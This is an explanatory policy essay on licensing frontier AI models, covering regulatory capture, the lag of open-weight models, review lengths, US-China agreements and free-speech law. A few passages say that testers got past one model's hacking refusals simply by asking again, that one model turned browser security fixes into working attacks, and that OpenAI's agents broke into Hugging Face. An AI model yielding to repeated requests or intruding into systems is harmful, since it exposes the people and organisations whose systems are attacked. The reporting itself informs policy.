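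Supporters of licensing reply that their proposals would reach very few firms. An application that cost $10m would double the cost of a $10m training run but add only 10% to a $100m one, and a compute threshold can exempt the cheaper run. The Center for American Progress counts three American developers with a clear lead (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and names three others that are building frontier models. The price of chips already keeps most companies from building such models.

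The reply is strong on fees but weaker on delay. OpenAI can keep earning money from its existing models while officials review the next one, whereas a company whose first model is under review has nothing to sell. Guha and colleagues also doubt that the number of models above any fixed threshold will stay small. If they are right, legislators would have to keep raising it.

Exempting newcomers from licensing can leave out important developers. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required licences only for companies with very large numbers of users and high sales. OpenAI was little known before it released ChatGPT, so such a rule would probably have missed it when ChatGPT changed the industry.

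The capture theory also fits recent events less well than those of 2023. If licensing favoured the leading developers so strongly, they would still be asking for it, but Altman has since turned against compulsory approval and Anthropic's draft bill contains no licence requirement. Capture could still come later, once a licensing office exists and its staff depend on a few companies for expertise and future jobs.

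### Models that need no permission

A national licence binds only developers the government can reach. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single score for each model, found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

A compute threshold makes this gap harder to police. The table uses Epoch's estimates, of which those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

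| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute | Epoch's score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No | No |
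| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |

The last four models' scores are within Epoch's margin of error of each other, but Kimi K2.5 used about 1/86 as much computing as Grok 4 and less than a third as much as GPT-4. A licensing threshold of 10^25 operations would cover all three closed models in the table but neither of the open ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted something like this. They note that the cost of training an image-recognition program to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or by half about every 15 months. At that rate, a model that costs $100m to train today would cost $10m in a little over four years. They conclude that licensing could delay the spread of a given ability by a few years at most, after which too many people could afford it for anyone to police them.

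Estimates of the lag differ, and the choice matters for policy:

- Four months for general ability, by Epoch's estimate of May 2026, against about three months in October 2025.
- Four to seven months for hacking, according to tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025.
- Six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
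- About eight months for one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, by the estimate of CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares private tests with public ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. This may be because developers tuned their models to the public tests. A range of four to eight months is therefore a safer estimate of the gap than any single figure.

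A developer that publishes its model's weights also gives up control of the safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. NIST (2026), the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, so even stronger refusals don't last. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

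A licensing law would also in effect grandfather the open-weight models already in circulation, since nobody can recall every copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework so far does not cover open models, including new ones. Officials are therefore reviewing only the models that a company could still withdraw.

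Openness has real defensive value, though. Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

### A 30-day review and an 18-month review

The harm a review does to the licensing country depends on how long the review takes and how foreign developers make progress. President Trump's June order allows up to 30 days for voluntary testing, and his order on nuclear power allows up to 18 months for a new reactor. Suppose an American company finishes a closed model at month 0, and foreign developers, who need no licence, normally publish an equally capable open model four months after such a release.

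| Length of review | When the licensed model comes out | When the open one comes out, if its makers work independently | When the open one comes out, if they must copy the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| 30 days | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
| 18 months | Month 18 | Month 4 | Month 22 |

If foreign developers work independently, a 30-day review uses up a quarter of the American company's lead. With an 18-month review, the public can download an equally capable model without safeguards 14 months before officials decide on the safer American one. If the foreign developers depend entirely on the American release, for example by training on the model's answers, the review delays everybody equally and the lead does not shrink.

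The truth presumably lies somewhere between. If L is the normal lag, R the length of the review, and d the share of the delay that passes to the followers, then

lead left after the review = L − (1 − d) × R

If followers trail the licensed model by four months and half of any review delay is passed on to them, a 30-day review leaves the licensed model 3.5 months ahead, and an 18-month review leaves it five months behind. The lead would survive an 18-month review only if at least 78% of the delay reached the followers. With CAISI's figure of eight months for the lag, the share would still have to be at least 56%, more than the half assumed here.

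Closed models' lead over open ones is valuable for safety as well as for profit. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A review shortens this time only if defenders also have to wait, so banks and hospitals would keep the full four months if they could use the model while officials test it. This favours a short review with early access for defenders over a long one like those for nuclear reactors.

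Reviewing closed models would still have some value. Some dangers come from whichever model is most capable, including from its use inside the company that built it, so delaying that model delays those dangers until a rival catches up. That delay would be a few months for each new level of ability, far less than advocates of licensing usually hope for.

### China and agreement between states

If every developer faced the same review, the lag between developers would stay the same however long the review took, because every model would be delayed equally. This is the main argument for an agreement between states, above all the United States and China. China already requires approval before chatbots open to the public, but it mainly reviews the content of their answers.

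Suppose a careful review of frontier models would cost each of two countries $10bn a year and, if both did it, prevent $30bn of expected harm to each. Each would then gain $20bn. If only one did it, that country would lose customers to the other, raising its cost to $20bn, and the unlicensed models abroad would cut the harm avoided to $5bn for each. The country acting alone would lose $15bn. Each would therefore want to join if it trusted the other to do so. But if a country could win more than $15bn of business from its partner by cheating, it would be tempted to cheat, and the agreement would need inspectors.

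AI seems least like nuclear power when it comes to inspection. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) note that nine states have nuclear weapons and that no widely publicised report describes a private group having one. They attribute this partly to secrecy, but also to the large-scale infrastructure needed to build a bomb. The largest AI training runs also need large-scale infrastructure, in the form of buildings full of chips, but a developer could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in a little over six months with only 1,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example.

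An agreement covering only the largest training runs could therefore rely on counting chips in a limited number of data centres, while one that also covered the models now close behind would need inspectors at thousands of sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the broader agreement to require severe surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation. Guha and colleagues think foreign developers would be hard to stop even if America's allies adopted similar licences. They also note that governments began controlling chips because software was so hard to track, and that companies may alter their products to avoid those controls.

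States could agree on a narrower rule, such as a ban on publishing the weights of any model that passes a set level of hacking ability. Chinese banks and power stations are as exposed to such models as American ones, so China would have its own reasons to accept the limit. But companies gain customers and influence by publishing these models, and a government that has backed them would have to give that up. The United States would also find it hard to ask for the limit while its own review excludes open models.

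### Is an AI model speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. A licensing requirement is a prior restraint if it covers speech, so the first dispute is over whether a model counts as speech.

Mark and Scher, who work for organisations concerned with the dangers of AI and who consider approval regulation a sound policy, treat training algorithms and model weights separately. They think courts would probably protect the algorithms, since engineers write, read and discuss them. Their main precedent is the 1999 encryption case, in which an appeals panel protected a mathematician's source code but did not extend the protection to object code, which only machines read. Mark and Scher compare a model's weights to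 object code, because nobody expresses an idea by choosing one of a trillion numbers.

Opponents of licensing answer that the comparison fails because a language model's function is to produce language. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a pamphlet is speaking with its help, much as a company speaks by paying for advertisements. Readers have rights too, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans specifically request communist propaganda mailed from abroad before the post office would deliver it, although the foreign senders had no constitutional rights to assert. Mark and Scher accept much of this and expect courts to protect what people write with a model, but not the model itself as a speaker.

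A rule can restrict protected speech and still be lawful. If it applies regardless of the message, the government must show that it substantially serves an important interest, and courts have often upheld controls on software under that test. In 2001, for instance, an appeals court accepted that code for copying DVDs was partly expressive but still allowed a ban on distributing it. If a rule targets a particular message, the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test.

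A licence for AI could restrict both what a model does, such as breaking into computers without permission, and what it says, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. The government has a good argument that its interest in preventing such explanations is compelling. Mark and Scher support that argument with a 2010 decision that let Congress ban training for designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful negotiation, without proof of an imminent attack. A requirement that a model be politically balanced would be much harder to defend.

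Safety testing may also affect lawful speech by accident. Mark and Scher cite research showing that safety training can shift a model's political slant, so critics could argue that compulsory tests would shape opinions as well as block weapons.

Secrecy rules for AI research would face a stricter standard than licences for models. To block a publication, the government must show that publishing it will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher take this test from the 1971 case in which newspapers won the right to print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A judge blocked a magazine's article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher see no clear precedent for restraining research because of a speculative danger, however large.

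For licences, they list four safeguards that courts have demanded:

1. clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
2. a prompt decision;
3. access to a court;
4. a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The fourth safeguard conflicts with the way licences normally work, which is to put the burden of proof on the applicant. If judges insisted on it, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, and the licence would work more like notification. But judges might not insist on it. In a 1990 case about licences for adult businesses in Dallas, three justices thought the city did not need to carry that burden where the licence did not judge the content of speech. For rules that ignore content and regulate only the time, place and manner of speech, such as permits for events in a public park, courts still require clear standards and access to a court, but not the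 other two safeguards.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a language model's output is speech. A licence for training runs looks safest from a free-speech challenge because it concerns the use of machines. A licence for publishing weights is more exposed, particularly if the publisher is an academic who wants other researchers to study them.

### Favours and threats

The libertarian Cato Institute and the liberal Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion about the powers that the Trump administration used over AI in 2026. Cato says the executive can declare a model unfit for release without a statute, a threshold, published reasons or an appeal. It offers no proof of a corrupt decision, but it reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, said export controls would probably be used again on a company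 that does not "cooperate". Cato considers this a possible case of jawboning, in which officials use threats to get what they have no power to order.

Cato warns that this or any future administration could easily use such powers against an AI company that it considers "too woke" or accuses of spreading misinformation. The Federal Trade Commission already intends to treat ideological bias in AI as a possible deceptive practice. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. It also cites the Defense Department's effort since February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to negotiate contract terms.

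These examples are mostly hypothetical, and both think tanks are describing powers that Congress never set out for this purpose. Their complaint therefore supports passing a statute as much as it opposes licensing. But a statute alone would not prevent abuse. The FCC conducted its early review of ABC's broadcast licences under a 1934 law whose test is the public interest, a phrase vague enough to cover almost any grievance.

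A licence can also make abuse easier to hide. To hurt a company with an export control, an official has to issue an order, which the company can publicise and challenge. Under a licensing system, the product stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so the same official need only delay the application.

### Tying the official's hands

Published criteria are the usual first remedy for abuse. Stern found that clear guidelines also shortened approval times for medical devices, so they help honest regulators too. But AI tests go out of date within months, and officials who may change the criteria at any time can do so with one company in mind. Officials could avoid this by judging each model by the rules in force when its developer applied, as the FAA does with aircraft.

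A deadline stops officials from blocking an application by not answering it, but only if the law specifies what happens when the deadline passes. A legislature could choose automatic approval, automatic refusal, or something in between, such as letting the developer serve a few hundred approved customers until officials decide. The lag calculation supports a deadline of weeks under any of these defaults.

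Written reasons for licensing decisions would let outsiders compare how officials treated similar models. In 1852, Congress required steamboat inspectors to give written reasons when they withdrew an engineer's licence. Some evidence about AI, such as the exact method for getting past a safeguard, would have to stay secret, but officials could publish their findings and show that evidence to a judge in private.

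Court review depends on the other remedies, since a judge needs criteria and reasons to review. It also has to be fast, because a one-year case would last about three times as long as a developer's lead. Even an administration that expected to lose in court might want that delay. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the general law on challenging agency decisions, so a licensing law would need to grant the right to court review expressly.

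The Center for American Progress would add two political checks. It wants any presidential power to restrict a model to be temporary, and it suggests letting Congress override a restriction. A time limit forces officials to justify a restriction again, but it can also end a control that is still needed, as happened to the security rules for chemical plants. An override would be a limited check because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a new law, which the president who made the decision could veto.
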